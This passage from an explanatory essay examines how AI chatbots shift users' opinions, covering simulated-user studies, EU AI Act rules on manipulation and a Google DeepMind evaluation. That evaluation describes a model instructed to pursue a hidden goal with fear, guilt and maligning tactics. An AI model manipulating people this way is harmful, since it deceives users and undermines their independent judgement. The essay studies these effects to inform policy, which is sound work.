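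The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions partly produced it. In every round, the researchers told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which nearly describes averaging. To test the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the researchers also kept each agent's first opinion in its prompt.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated debates on contested real-world topics with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The agents' opinions drifted towards a position that depended on the model and the topic, regardless of where they started. Adding this drift to the equations reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

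The drift would distort a test of persuasion even if the test had a control group. Suppose real users start at 0.4 with λ = 0.1, and a chatbot with β = 0.1 argues for 0.8. They end at 0.6, a shift of 0.2. Simulated users have the same parameters but also give a weight of 0.05 to their model's own view, 0.7, a competing influence that real users don't have. They drift to 0.5 without the chatbot and reach 0.62 with it, so the measured effect is only 0.12.

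Akbar and colleagues tried to control such drift by storing each agent's belief as a number outside the language model, which only wrote and read the messages. They could then set each agent's stubbornness and recover the correct ranking from the conversations. But the model's small misreadings of messages still accumulated. When 20 very open-minded agents started with an average belief of 0.50, they converged on 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Akbar and colleagues state that their simulations do not predict how human opinions change.

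The most direct comparison with people is discouraging. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each participant read three Reddit comments on a topic and answered again. The researchers then had six language models attempt to reproduce each person's second answer from their demographic details, personality scores and first answer.

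Five of the six models showed no significant average bias, which is the most favourable result for replacing human volunteers with models. But their individual predictions were poor, with an average error ranging from 0.64 to 0.90 on a five-point scale. That is 0.16 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least three times an influence budget of 0.05. The models also changed their answers more often than people did but by smaller amounts, leaned towards neutral positions, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

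All six models failed without the participants' first answers. Demographic and personality details did not help consistently. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation that starts with real opinions can still drift away from realistic ones over many rounds, and a test of slow, cumulative persuasion would need many rounds.

Simulated users could still help find faults. If a chatbot that is supposed to hold one position keeps shifting its stated position slightly beyond the user's, a simulation should reveal it, because the fault is in what the chatbot states. Estimating how far real people would change their opinions in response requires human participants.

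### What present rules restrict

The most relevant legal ban is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording, which contains no numerical threshold.

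Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, all these conditions must hold together. The ban requires a "substantial impact" on behaviour rather than a minor influence. The guidelines judge this using consumer law's concept of the average consumer, which they note "is not a statistical test", so an authority does not have to prove that the system affected a certain percentage of people. The authority also does not have to prove intent, because the ban also covers manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone wanting it to.

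The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, so a chatbot could legally use accurate arguments, openly presented, to move an undecided user from 0.5 to 0.65 on the wealth tax, or even to 0.95. If it deceived the user with invented statistics, an authority would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and a changed opinion about a tax is not obviously any of these.

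The guidelines also make the ban a poor fit for the population-level problem. Under them, the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". A system that moved ten million users by 0.03 in the same direction would probably fall outside the ban.

Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the Act for covering behaviour but not preferences, since a system might change what someone wants long before it affects what they do. The final text still refers to behaviour. The Commission's guidelines partly meet the objection by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but they still require a distorted decision and harm.

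Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since February 2025, but according to a report published by the Council of the EU, the rules for enforcing it applied only from 2 August 2026. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding in *Prohibited practices* and says each case needs its own assessment. Developers therefore can't calculate in advance how much influence the ban allows.

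The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues.

Company policies have focused on the methods a system uses to influence people. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to manipulate users and to support their independent thinking. Part of its reasoning is that a system that talks with so many people could affect a society more by nudging them than one person could. The constitution sets no numerical limit on how far an honest argument may move someone. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

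### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues come closest to making the measurement a limit would need. Their nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. One group talked with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second group talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards.

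In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's messages contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The two models were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people was associated with more. A developer that removed every manipulative tactic might therefore reduce its system's influence very little, so a rule against these tactics can't replace a limit on how much the system changes people's beliefs. This doesn't justify allowing the tactics, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as harmful in themselves.

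The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In health, people who talked with the model that had no instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards.

The evaluation does not test a limit on belief shift, and its main measures would not suit one. These record whether people crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale or became firmer on the side they already favoured. A move from 10 to 45 would not count as a change of sides, as with the threshold of 0.5. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures how much more persuasive the model was than slanted reading material. A model only as persuasive as the cards would appear to have no effect, however far both had moved people.

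Since participants gave their opinions from 0 to 100, the same design could measure the average shift if it added a control group without slanted material, but it would need more participants. Each condition in each study had about 370 people, which is enough to detect a shift of about 0.06 if opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3. Combining the three countries would lower the detectable shift to about 0.035, but could hide that the system exceeds the limit in one of them.
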